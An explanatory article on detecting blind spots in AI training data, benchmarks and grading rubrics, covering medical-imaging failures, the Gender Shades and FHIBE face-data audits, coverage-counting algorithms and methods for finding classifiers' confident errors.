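# Detecting blind spots in AI training data and evaluation rubrics

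## What a blind spot is and how its detection is tested

In AI research, a blind spot is a kind of input, fact, requirement or error that a system's data or tests do not represent. A model can fail every such case without any effect on its scores. Researchers have looked for blind spots in collections of photographs, medical labels, published tests of language models and, more recently, the rubrics that one AI system uses to grade another.

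Even when a test includes the relevant cases, an average score can hide failures on them. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five models that read medical images on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about seven findings on chest X-rays. The most accurate overall, MedGemma-4B, answered 70% of the questions correctly but detected only 38% of the 432 collapsed lungs. Lingshu-7B answered 62% correctly overall but detected 67% of the collapsed lungs, and two other models detected none.

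A model is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers using examples, called the training data, until the model's outputs come close to the desired ones. A classifier is a model trained to sort inputs into classes, such as X-rays with and without a fracture. A language model learns to predict text, and with further training it can answer questions, write code or carry out long tasks. That further training often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a scoring rule rates them, and the adjustments make highly rated behaviour more likely. The rating may come from a second language model. Any language model that assesses a response is a judge, whatever its instructions. A grader is a model that decides whether a response meets each criterion on a written list.

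### Four places where something can be missing

Blind spots are most familiar in training data. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) cites the example of a system that calls any dog in the snow a wolf. If every wolf in a photo collection stands in snow and every dog on grass, the collection has no examples that separate the animal from its background. Dogs in snow are a slice, a group of inputs that share a feature, and here the slice is empty. Collections of face photographs can lack whole groups of people in the same way.

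Labels, the answers attached to the examples, can be too coarse. In a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays, one label covers every collapsed lung. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through a model's errors on this set and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert as treatment. Oakden-Rayner's team then scored the model separately on collapsed lungs with and without drains. The score is the chance that the model ranks a diseased image above a healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing. The model scored 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without, so it did worse on the untreated patients, who were the ones in danger. The overall score of 0.87 hid this gap because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images had drains.

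A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and describe a gap that can arise when benchmarks reuse convenient material. For example, mathematics exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark built from their questions gives little evidence of how a model handles large, awkward numbers. Reusing convenient material is common among the benchmarks reviewed, as 12% took their tasks only from data that was readily at hand and another 27% did so in part.

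The last place is the rubric, a list of criteria, usually weighted, for grading a response. Each criterion is a single requirement that can be checked, usually with a yes or no. In the medical benchmark HealthBench, for instance, clinicians wrote the criteria. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from office work. A user asks for a column of totals in one sheet of a sales workbook and wants the other sheets left alone. The rubric checks that the column exists, that the sums are right and that the other sheets are unchanged. An attempt that enters formulas gets the same score as one that calculates the totals separately and pastes them in, although the pasted totals will be wrong as soon as somebody edits a sales figure.

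A rubric can miss errors of omission, where a response leaves out something it should include, and errors of commission, where it adds or alters something wrongly. Leaving the oven temperature out of a recipe is an omission, and printing the wrong temperature is a commission. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), reports that a list of what to look at also gives a judge licence to ignore the rest. *When Rubrics Fail*, by Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that because developers now use rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, an error that no criterion catches goes unpenalised in training as well as in testing.

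### Why absence needs a reference

Looking for blind spots by checking where a model is unsure misses unknown unknowns, which are errors the model makes with high confidence. For example, Kale and Bajwa found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the two models that missed all the collapsed lungs, was on average 97.6% confident in its answers about them and right half the time. Catching such errors requires some independent idea of what should be there.

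Database researchers have worked out the logic of this for lists of facts. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a database that lists winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics. If a physicist is not on the list, either the physicist never won or nobody entered the prize, and the database has no information to distinguish the two cases. Suppose an outside source puts the number of winners at 218 and the database holds 150. The database's coverage, the share of the relevant items that it represents, is 150/218, or 69%. Sixty-eight names are missing, but the count alone is not enough to identify them.

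The calculation assumes a complete list to divide by, which exists only for subjects with clear boundaries, such as the member states of the United Nations. Razniewski and colleagues give Albert Einstein's hobbies as an example of a subject without such a list, since the violin counts but it is unclear whether walks or eating chocolate do. Most of what AI benchmarks claim to measure is similarly open-ended. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues compare such benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to show everything in the world. It has rooms for carrots and for tall things, and a door marked "Everything Else" that opens onto the street.

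In practice, therefore, people decide whether something is missing from a dataset, benchmark or rubric by comparing it with a reference. The reference may be a list of population groups, a source document, an expert's criteria, a batch of other attempts at the same task, or the concepts that researchers can read out of a model's internal activity. The comparison can't reveal anything that the reference also lacks. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a longer list of labels helps only with the subgroups its author thought of. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), sorting medical images by the attributes in the clinical records has the same limit, because it misses differences in the images that nobody recorded. Comparing several attempts at a spreadsheet task shows where they differ but misses any mistake they all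 share.

Comparing a rubric with a reference answer can also suggest gaps that don't exist. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that has language models write and refine rubrics, compares a rubric with one good answer to find points the rubric omits. According to its instructions, some of these points may apply only to the approach that answer took. Sometimes the reference is wrong. AI reviewers who audited 19 rubric repairs for Hasanbeig and colleagues judged the benchmark's reference solution to be mistaken in 11 of the tasks.

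For any finite, fixed set of criteria, some true measure of quality has zero correlation with the rubric's scores. Chen and colleagues take the proof of this theorem from CARMO, a 2025 paper. The theorem rules out a rubric that works for every purpose, but it does not show that anyone would care about the uncorrelated measure.

### Gaps and faults

Educational testing had terms for these problems long before AI benchmarks existed. A construct is the quality that a test is supposed to measure, such as mathematical knowledge. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick named two threats to any test of a construct. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores rise or fall for reasons outside the construct, as when a science test contains such difficult prose that poor readers lose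 marks. Messick held that both threats are present in every assessment.

A blind spot is something that training data or an evaluation rubric underrepresents. Repeating a test does not reveal its blind spots, because a benchmark can return the same score every time and still cover too little of what it is meant to measure, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes.

In AI evaluation, it helps to distinguish a gap, where nothing checks a requirement, from a fault, where something checks it wrongly. Nothing checked for the pasted totals in the spreadsheet, so that was a gap. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a fault when they used language models to audit a scientific benchmark in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*. One task asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecular structure, but the scoring program searched the answer for the drug's ordinary name, so anyone who followed the instructions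 would fail. Rubric researchers make a similar distinction. Hasanbeig and colleagues distinguish incomplete rubrics from unfair criteria, and the taxonomy in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) has one category for missing criteria and another for misaligned or rigid ones.

Faults and gaps call for different searches. A fault that rejects good work leaves evidence, because eventually someone whose correct answer was marked wrong complains. A gap tends to let bad work pass, which few people complain about.

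### Three ways to test a detector

A blind spot detector may be a person, an algorithm or an AI system. Testing how well it works requires knowing at least some of the right answers. Researchers get these by planting gaps, reusing gaps already on record, or asking experts to check what the detector flags.

Researchers have the most control over a test when they plant the blind spots themselves. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) generated simple pictures of squares, circles and other shapes and trained classifiers to say whether a square was present. They deliberately mislabeled training images with certain combinations of features, so that each classifier failed on those combinations but was about 99% accurate elsewhere. They then ran four search algorithms that group images on which a classifier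 does badly. The best algorithm found 88% of the planted blind spots on average, and about 2% of the groups it returned matched no planted blind spot.

The same experiment shows the limits of testing with planted blind spots. On real photographs, the best algorithm found 48% of the planted blind spots, even though the researchers had relaxed the rule for what counted as a find. They could not calculate what share of the reported groups were wrong, because a classifier of real photographs also has natural blind spots that nobody has listed, and a group that matches no planted blind spot may be one of those. The researchers also say it is an open question whether blind spots made with false labels resemble natural ones.

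The usual method for text is to plant a known error in otherwise unchanged material and see whether an evaluator notices it. Farrow and colleagues planted single errors in medical answers and kept the rubric's criteria out of the process that wrote the errors. Someone who had read the rubric could have picked errors that were sure to be caught or sure to be missed.

A detector can be tested on whether it recovers documented gaps, which are real flaws rather than artificial ones. Experts had already revised 17 of 50 tasks in a bioinformatics benchmark. Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 separate issues and counted how many their AI auditors found independently. The list includes only what earlier reviewers noticed, so if an auditor finds a genuine defect that they overlooked, it counts as a mismatch. Tu and colleagues therefore describe their figure as agreement with the experts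 rather than precision. The list must also come from somebody other than the detector. For a second benchmark, the only known defects were 12 that the audit itself had found and the benchmark's developers had then confirmed. This confirmation shows that the defects are real, but not how many others there were.

That confirmation by the authors is a form of expert review, the most direct check on whether a flag is right. Expert review can also confirm a discovery that no earlier list contains. But reviewers who see only the flagged items can't tell what the detector missed. Experts also sometimes disagree. Farrow and colleagues had two clinical reviewers judge whether each of 117 planted errors would change a patient's diagnosis or management, and they agreed on 69% of the errors.

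### Counting hits and false alarms

Three figures describe a detector's performance. Recall is the share of real cases of a flaw that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The false-alarm rate is the share of items without that flaw that it flags.

A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, so recall alone is a poor measure of detection. Kale and Bajwa's figures for MedGemma come close to this. The model was asked about atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, in 432 X-rays that showed it and 432 that did not. It flagged 95% of the first group and 68% of the second. That makes about 409 correct flags and 295 false alarms, a precision of 58%.

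Precision also depends on how common the flaw is. If only 50 X-rays in 1,000 showed atelectasis, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give about 47 correct flags and 649 false alarms, and precision would drop to 7%. Defects are similarly rare when someone searches a large benchmark for a handful of them, so a detector that did well on a test set half full of flaws may produce mostly false alarms there.

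Planted errors allow one further measure, because every flawed response has a sound twin. Farrow and colleagues score both with the same rubric and grader and calculate the paired AUROC, which is how often the sound version outscores its flawed twin, with ties counted as half:

paired AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ number of pairs

A value of 1 means the sound version always wins, and 0.5 is chance. If the sound version wins 30 of 100 pairs, ties 60 and loses 10, the value is (30 + 60 ÷ 2) ÷ 100 = 0.60.

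The rubric put the sound version ahead in only 30 of the 100 pairs, so a score of 0.60 does not mean that it caught 60 errors. A different rubric with 60 wins, 40 losses and no ties would also get 0.60, but it would have a different problem, because its scores would change with every error but often in the wrong direction. A large share of ties suggests a gap in the rubric, where no criterion responds to the flaw. Farrow and colleagues give the example of two medical answers that get indistinguishable scores, although one is safe and the other has a hundredfold error in the dose.

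## People missing from face-image data

Before 2018, researchers could compare face-analysis software's errors on men and women, and sometimes on rough ethnic groups, but had no good way to compare its errors on lighter and darker skin. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested software that labels faces as male or female, it used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of the ten locations it included was in Africa or the Caribbean. Farinella and Dugelay (2012) divided faces only into Caucasian and non-Caucasian, and concluded that ethnicity had no effect. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) added skin tone as a category.

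### Adding skin type

Gender Shades began with two existing photo collections. IJB-A, a NIST benchmark from 2015, held photographs of 500 public figures, and its makers had aimed for geographic diversity. Adience, from 2014, held 2,194 people whose pictures were clear enough to label. One of the two researchers assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The researchers chose skin type over race because skin colour varies widely within a racial category and because racial categories differ between countries.

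Lighter-skinned people made up 80% of the face dataset IJB-A and 86% of another, Adience. IJB-A had 297 lighter-skinned men and 22 darker-skinned women. Many datasets are skewed this way because a face detector selected their photographs, which leaves out any face the detector misses. IJB-A's makers avoided detectors for that reason, but their dataset was still skewed.

To build a more balanced test set, Buolamwini and Gebru gathered the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and their populations are towards opposite ends of the skin-colour range. A dermatologist made the final decision on each skin type. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the set, and lighter-skinned men, still the largest group, made up 30%.

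In April and May 2017, the researchers used products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ to label the face in each portrait as male or female. The table gives the percentage of each group that the products mislabelled.

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
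| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The overall error rate depends heavily on who is in the test. If IBM's error rate on each group had stayed the same but the test had used IJB-A's mix of groups, its overall error would have been about 5%, not 12%. Splitting the results by one attribute reveals only part of the problem. IBM's 22% error on darker faces combines 35% for women with 12% for men. At Face++, comparing darker and lighter men would have shown no problem.

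Photo quality could also have explained the errors, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and the parliament included both lighter- and darker-skinned members. The error rates on darker-skinned women there were 24% for Microsoft, 36% for Face++ and 33% for IBM. Microsoft's product made no other errors on the South African portraits. There were only 27 lighter-skinned women for comparison, but the pattern matches the full set.

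The audit could not establish the cause, since none of the companies had disclosed its training data. It is reasonable to infer from the public collections that the products were trained on too few images of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru also suggest that skin colour may correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that the training data lacked. Confidence scores would have given only a weak warning. IBM's product, the only one to supply them, was wrong on a third of the darker women, but its scores for that group were mostly between about 0.75 and 1.

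All three companies released new versions within seven months. In a retest on the same portraits in August 2018, the gap in error rates between the best and worst groups had narrowed from 21 percentage points to under 2 at Microsoft, from 34 to under 4 at Face++ and from 34 to 17 at IBM. IBM repeated the test itself and reported a 3.5% error rate on darker women, compared with 17% in the independent retest, because it counted only answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence. Two companies that the first audit had not examined did worse on darker women. Amazon's product mislabelled 31% of them and Kairos's mislabelled 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter men.

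These gains concern one task and one set of portraits. NIST later tested 189 algorithms, many of them on deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

### Counting every combination

Buolamwini and Gebru knew which two attributes to combine. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, automated the search across every combination of attributes a dataset records.

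Asudeh and colleagues define groups by patterns, which fix the values of some attributes and leave the rest open. For example, "darker-skinned woman" fixes skin tone and gender but leaves age and glasses open. Their algorithm counts the people who match a pattern and calls the pattern uncovered if the count falls below a threshold. The user sets the threshold, though Asudeh and colleagues mention a statistical rule of thumb of about 30. Every narrower version of an uncovered pattern is also uncovered, so the algorithm avoids repetition by reporting only maximal uncovered patterns. These fall below the threshold but would reach it if any one of their fixed values were left open.

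The example below uses IJB-A's figures. The totals on the right are real, but the split by glasses is invented to add a third attribute.

| | Glasses | No glasses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Darker men | 26 | 54 | 80 |
| Lighter women | 35 | 66 | 101 |
| Lighter men | 90 | 207 | 297 |

Each of the three attributes can take either of its two values or be left unspecified, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 patterns. With a threshold of 30 people, every single value passes easily, and even the rarest, darker skin, has 102. Among the pairs, darker-skinned women fail with 22. This shortage doesn't show in the separate totals for darker-skinned people and for women, because most of the darker-skinned people are men and most of the women are lighter-skinned.

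Three of the eight full combinations also fail. Two of them, darker women with and without glasses, lie inside a pattern that has already failed, so the algorithm leaves them out. The third, darker men with glasses, has 26 people and goes on the list because every broader pattern passes. There are 80 darker men, 116 men with glasses and 32 darker-skinned people with glasses. This leaves two maximal uncovered patterns, darker women and darker men with glasses. Recruiting eight more darker women would bring the first up to the threshold of 30, but both narrower groups inside it would still be below 30. Bringing every full combination up to the threshold would take 42 more people.

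Asudeh and colleagues found the same kind of gap in real records when they applied the method to data on 6,889 people, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected while investigating software that predicts reoffending. They used sex, age, race and marital status, with a threshold of only 10. Each value passed on its own, but the data had 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of them pairs. It included only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended repeatedly, so a model could learn that all widowed Hispanic people reoffend.

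To test whether a gap of this kind does harm, the researchers removed all Hispanic women from the training data for a classifier that predicts reoffending, then tested the classifier on 20 of those women. It was right for fewer than half of them, compared with 76% accuracy overall. Accuracy on the group rose as the researchers added other Hispanic women back to the training data, with smaller gains after about 40 women. Because the test included only 20 people, each person changes the result by five percentage points, so the figure of 40 is rough.

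The count is also a poor guide to how much harm a gap will do. Asudeh and colleagues repeated the removal with two other groups, men and women whose race was labelled "other" in the data. Accuracy was 59% on the men and 39% on the women, probably because the men more closely resembled the people still in the data.

Each additional two-valued attribute triples the number of patterns, so ten attributes give 59,049 patterns and twenty give about 3.5 billion. In the researchers' tests, counting them all never finished within the time limit. Their faster algorithms use the nesting of patterns. One works from broad patterns to narrow ones until it finds one that fails, goes back up to the broadest failing pattern, and then discards everything that contains that pattern or lies inside it. This saves time but doesn't always leave a manageable list. A sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes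 and a threshold of 50 produced several thousand maximal uncovered patterns.

Many entries on such a list are gaps that nobody needs to fix. Few teenagers have graduate degrees, for instance, so a dataset that includes none of them is not deficient. Asudeh and colleagues rely on a human expert to choose the attributes and to remove such combinations.

The choice of attributes is the more serious limit. Adience came with labels for sex, but Buolamwini and Gebru had to add the skin types themselves, and without them the algorithm could not have counted people by skin type. Methods that look for a classifier's confident errors don't need recorded attributes. Even with the added labels, Adience would have passed a threshold of 30, because it has about 160 darker-skinned women. The threshold detects groups that are nearly absent, and a group can pass it and still be a small minority.

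### What a datasheet can record

The makeup of a dataset has to be recorded before anyone can check it. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet like those supplied with electronic components. The dataset's creators would answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. Two of the questions bear directly on missing people: whether the data represent the larger population they came from and how this was verified, and which subpopulations the dataset identifies and how large each is.

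Data cards are a lighter version of datasheets, and Google released one with its Open Images dataset. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes data cards as documentation for teams, and recommends that organisations require a datasheet for every training dataset before adding it to their registries.

The sample datasheet that Gebru and colleagues wrote for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used 2007 collection, shows how much a datasheet depends on what somebody has already measured. The collection's creators had released no demographic figures. The datasheet uses figures from a 2014 paper, for which paid online workers judged each person's age, sex and race. They judged 77.5% of the people to be male and 83.5% to be white. The datasheet's percentages for white, Black and Asian people add up to exactly 100, leaving no share for people of any other race. The datasheet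 does not report skin type or disability.

Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains, and that the people who write it can't foresee every use of the data. The labels needed to find a bias may not exist, sometimes because collecting them would invade people's privacy. They also oppose automating datasheets, because they want creators to think through the questions while they can still change how the data is collected. Answering the questions can help only with gaps the creators are able to recognise.

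### FHIBE and later audits

Developers who fill a gap in face data need consent from the people in the new photographs. After *Gender Shades*, IBM compiled a more varied set of face photographs from Flickr without asking the people pictured. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang, who leads AI governance at Sony, calls this a catch-22 because developers who wanted to measure bias had to rely on data collected without proper consent.

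Her team's alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 paid volunteers, who can withdraw their pictures at any time. The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists costs of about $308,500 for the images and another $450,000 for quality checks, legal work and the data platform, not counting the 25 Sony staff who worked on the benchmark.

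FHIBE records more than sex and skin type. The volunteers reported their own ancestry, pronouns, age, skin tone and hairstyle, and the records also cover lighting, weather and setting. These extra attributes exposed disparities that a test like *Gender Shades* could not separate out. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) reports that some models misgendered people whose hairstyles departed from gender norms, some associated African ancestry with rural surroundings, and some produced toxic language in response to certain gendered prompts. The hairstyle finding fits Buolamwini and Gebru's earlier suspicion that gender presentation, as well as skin colour, contributed to some of the errors.

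The new benchmark also has gaps, which its datasheet describes in unusual detail. The plan was to spread people evenly over 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry. Each group would have had only about 40 people, so a modest imbalance could leave one with fewer than 30. The benchmark ended up with too many younger people and people of African or Asian ancestry, and too few older people and lighter-skinned people.

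Sony deliberately excluded other groups. It took no children, for privacy reasons, and no residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, or the US states of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Volunteers also had to pass a short English test. Some reported disabilities or pregnancy, but Sony releases that information only as totals, so outside researchers can't check whether a model fails on disabled people.

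FHIBE's terms of use also forbid inferring the volunteers' gender or race from the pictures, which seems to rule out repeating the *Gender Shades* test on it. They forbid using the dataset to evaluate tools for law enforcement, although police use of face recognition was one of the main worries behind the original audit.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports that disparities between groups persist in image models as capacity grows, and that models combining vision and language can widen them by picking up misleading associations in training. Ordinary training with carefully chosen settings often did as well as methods designed to remove bias. Adding altered copies of the training images could improve both overall accuracy and parity between groups.

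Such models now also do more than recognize faces. *FairLens* (2026) tests how vision-language models make high-stakes decisions about people, including whether they decline to answer when a picture contains too little evidence. A face benchmark would not measure that, even if its skin types were perfectly balanced.

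## Searching for the confident errors of a classifier

Counting the people in a dataset reveals gaps only in the attributes that were recorded. Another way to find blind spots is to start from a classifier's mistakes and work out what they have in common. The hardest mistakes to find are the confident ones, called unknown unknowns, because reviewers usually spend their time on cases where the classifier is unsure.

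### Paying people to fool a classifier

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a classifier that looks for web pages containing hate speech so that advertisers can avoid them. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the classifier is wrong about 5% of hateful pages and 5% of harmless ones, a reviewer who checks pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the classifier missed. About 1,000 of those 20,000 will be harmless pages that it wrongly flagged.

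The researchers instead paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. They needed several attempts to design the payments. At first they offered one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each confirmed error, but confirmation took minutes to hours, so workers couldn't tell how they were doing. The researchers then showed workers the classifier's decision immediately. Workers began submitting harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which are much easier to find than missed hate speech. Some submitted random pages and claimed that the classifier was wrong about them.

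The final version had a separate task for each kind of error and tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. A page that the classifier got wrong with nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and a mistake at 75% confidence earned less.

For comparison, student reviewers checked a sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence. The hate speech classifier was wrong on 9% of the pages they checked and 27% of the pages players submitted. For an adult content classifier, the figures were 16% and 25%. A quarter of the errors that players found were offensive pages classified as harmless with 100% confidence, while most of the errors that reviewers found were pages the classifier had come close to getting right.

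These percentages measure precision. The experiment could not measure recall because nobody knew how many offensive pages the classifiers were missing across the web. Players also saw the classifier's output before deciding what to submit, which gave them an advantage over a reviewer working through a sample.

Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether the players had found patterns or just oddities. They trained a new model on some of the players' finds to separate offensive pages from harmless ones, and it did well on the rest of the finds. It did badly on the errors from the ordinary review, and a model trained on those errors did badly on the players' finds, so the two methods had evidently uncovered different weaknesses.

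Players in this game had to guess where the classifier might fail. Vandenhof (2019), in *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, instead guided the search with an algorithm that learned simple rules approximating the classifier's confident predictions. Workers then looked for examples that broke a rule.

Google applied the idea to photographs in a public contest, Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning (CATS4ML), which closed in April 2021. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) explains that entrants searched the Open Images collection for pictures that people can label reliably but that models confidently get wrong. Each entry paired a picture with a label, such as "bird", "muffin" or "nurse", and scored if human raters disagreed with the average prediction of several models.

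For *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024), ten people submitted 10,668 different image-label pairs. The researchers tested the pairs on six image models and collected judgements from raters in the United States, India and Canada. They treated a pair as clear if about two-thirds of its raters agreed, and 38.5% of the pairs failed that test. Raters disagreed over whether the label "bird" fitted paintings of birds, a team's bird mascot and a whole roast chicken. The researchers also worded the question in two ways for 8,326 of the pairs, asking first whether the label fitted the picture and then whether a model's answer was correct. The overall verdict changed for 36% of them.

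Among the 6,564 clear pairs, 73% fooled at least one model and 11% (710 pairs) fooled all six. Raters attributed more than half of those 710 to visual resemblance, as when a bat looks like a bird, and also often cited unusual depictions and misleading backgrounds. The 710 pairs make up about 7% of all submissions. Even this figure may overstate the number of unknown unknowns, because Parrish and colleagues counted every wrong answer, even when the model was unsure.

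### Spending a labelling budget

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, used an algorithm to choose which inputs to check, and people only labelled them. Their main example is a classifier that tells cats from dogs. All the dogs in its training data are black and all the cats are white or brown, so it can separate them by colour alone. It then confidently classifies a white dog as a cat.

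The method needs only the classifier's answers and confidence scores, not access to its workings or training data. The user names a critical class, one where false positives have serious consequences, and sets a confidence threshold, which was 65% in the experiments. The search pool is every input that the classifier put in that class with confidence above the threshold. In the experiments, the algorithm could obtain the true labels for a fifth of the pool.

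In the first phase, the algorithm divides the pool into groups, each defined by a short rule about features. For text, a rule might require that a review contain one word and lack another. Each rule has a penalty, which is low if the rule is short and its inputs resemble one another, in both features and confidence, more than they resemble the inputs under other rules. The algorithm repeatedly picks the rule that covers the most ungrouped inputs relative to its penalty, until every input has a group.

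The second phase treats the groups like slot machines with unknown payouts, a standard problem in statistics called the multi-armed bandit. Finding an error earns a reward of 1, and every label has a cost, which the algorithm subtracts after multiplying it by 0.2. After trying one input from each group, the algorithm always draws next from the group with the highest score:

score = average reward so far + √(2 × ln(all labels bought) ÷ labels bought in this group)

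The first term favours groups that have already produced errors, and the second favours groups the algorithm has barely explored. Suppose the algorithm has obtained 100 labels, 40 of them in group A with an average reward of 0.5 and 4 in group B with an average of 0.25. A scores 0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98 and B scores 0.25 + 1.52 = 1.77, so the next label goes to B. If B's average stays at 0.25, A will score higher than B once B has about 18 labels.

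The algorithm never draws the same input twice, so every error it finds leaves one fewer error to find in that group, and old results become a worse guide to what remains. It therefore weights each old result by the number of inputs left in the group now, divided by the number left when it got that result. If 30 inputs were left then and 15 are left now, the result has a weight of one half.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known gaps between training and test data. For two collections of sentences about films, they removed some kinds of sentence from the training data. For Amazon reviews, they trained on electronics and tested on books. For the fourth dataset, 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, they trained only on black dogs and cats of other colours.

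The grouping concentrated the errors. A measure of how evenly they were spread across the groups was 32% to 37% lower than when the researchers shuffled the same inputs at random among groups of the same sizes. They judged the second phase by its regret, the reward it lost compared with an ideal strategy that always drew from the best group. The second phase had the lowest regret on three datasets and came a close second on the Amazon reviews. On the pictures, the full method also beat random sampling, a method that checked the least confident cases first, and two methods that picked the inputs least like the training data. It drew often from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and less often from white cats, which the training data included.

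Regret curves compare strategies, but they do not show what share of the confident errors the method found. The method also assumes that errors cluster and that the available features can separate those clusters from everything else. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that without informative features, no algorithm could do better than blind search.

Bansal and Weld (2018) argued that giving the algorithm a fixed reward for every error encourages it to keep collecting near-copies of the same one, and they proposed rewarding errors spread across the whole pool instead. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, found that this reward was also flawed, because on all four of Bansal and Weld's datasets, checking the least confident cases first earned more of it than the algorithm designed for it.

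Maurer and Bennette also questioned whether a confident error is always a discovery. If a classifier is 90% confident about each of 100 inputs and gets 10 wrong, its confidence was accurate. Thirty errors would show that it was overconfident. At the 65% threshold, a classifier with accurate confidence scores would be wrong about a third of the time, so many of the errors found there would be expected. Their algorithm rewards errors more at higher confidence, about 1.0 at 65% and 4.6 at 99%, and they report that it found overconfident errors more consistently than earlier methods. This objection doesn't apply to the best finds in *Beat the Machine*, because a classifier that reports 100% confidence should never be wrong.

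### Grouping errors into slices

Slice discovery is for images that already have correct labels, so the user knows which ones the classifier got wrong. It aims to find groups of similar images on which the classifier does badly, without any record of attributes such as skin type or weather.

Most methods represent each image by an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from it. Images with similar content tend to get similar numbers, so an algorithm can treat the embeddings as points in space and look for regions where errors cluster.

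*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, so the embedding of a photograph of a snowy street is close to that of the words "snowy street".

Domino then sorts the images into slices with a mixture model, a statistical model that assumes the data come from several overlapping groups. Each slice has a centre and a spread in the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. Domino adjusts these until they fit the data as well as possible, using this formula for how well an image fits a slice:

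fit = P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × P(true label | slice)^γ × P(prediction | slice)^γ

The vertical bar means "given". The user chooses the exponent γ. A higher value produces slices whose images share the same kind of error, such as false positives, and a lower value produces slices whose images look more alike.

Finally, Domino describes each slice in words. It averages the embeddings of the slice's images and subtracts the average for its most common class, which leaves what is distinctive about the slice. It then picks the closest match from a list of thousands of phrases. For example, if a bird classifier wrongly reports birds in pictures of empty sky, the description should mention sky.

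Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had at least one known slice on which the classifier did badly. Some of these slices were rare in the training data and some had many wrong labels. In others the classifier could rely on a misleading association, as when it uses a chest drain to recognise a collapsed lung. Domino found the known slices in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first named the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice.

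A much simpler method, grouping images by true label and prediction, beat Domino's mixture model on photographs with misleading associations. It put all the false positives in one group, for example. When most of a classifier's errors have the same cause, its false positives may already form a recognisable group.

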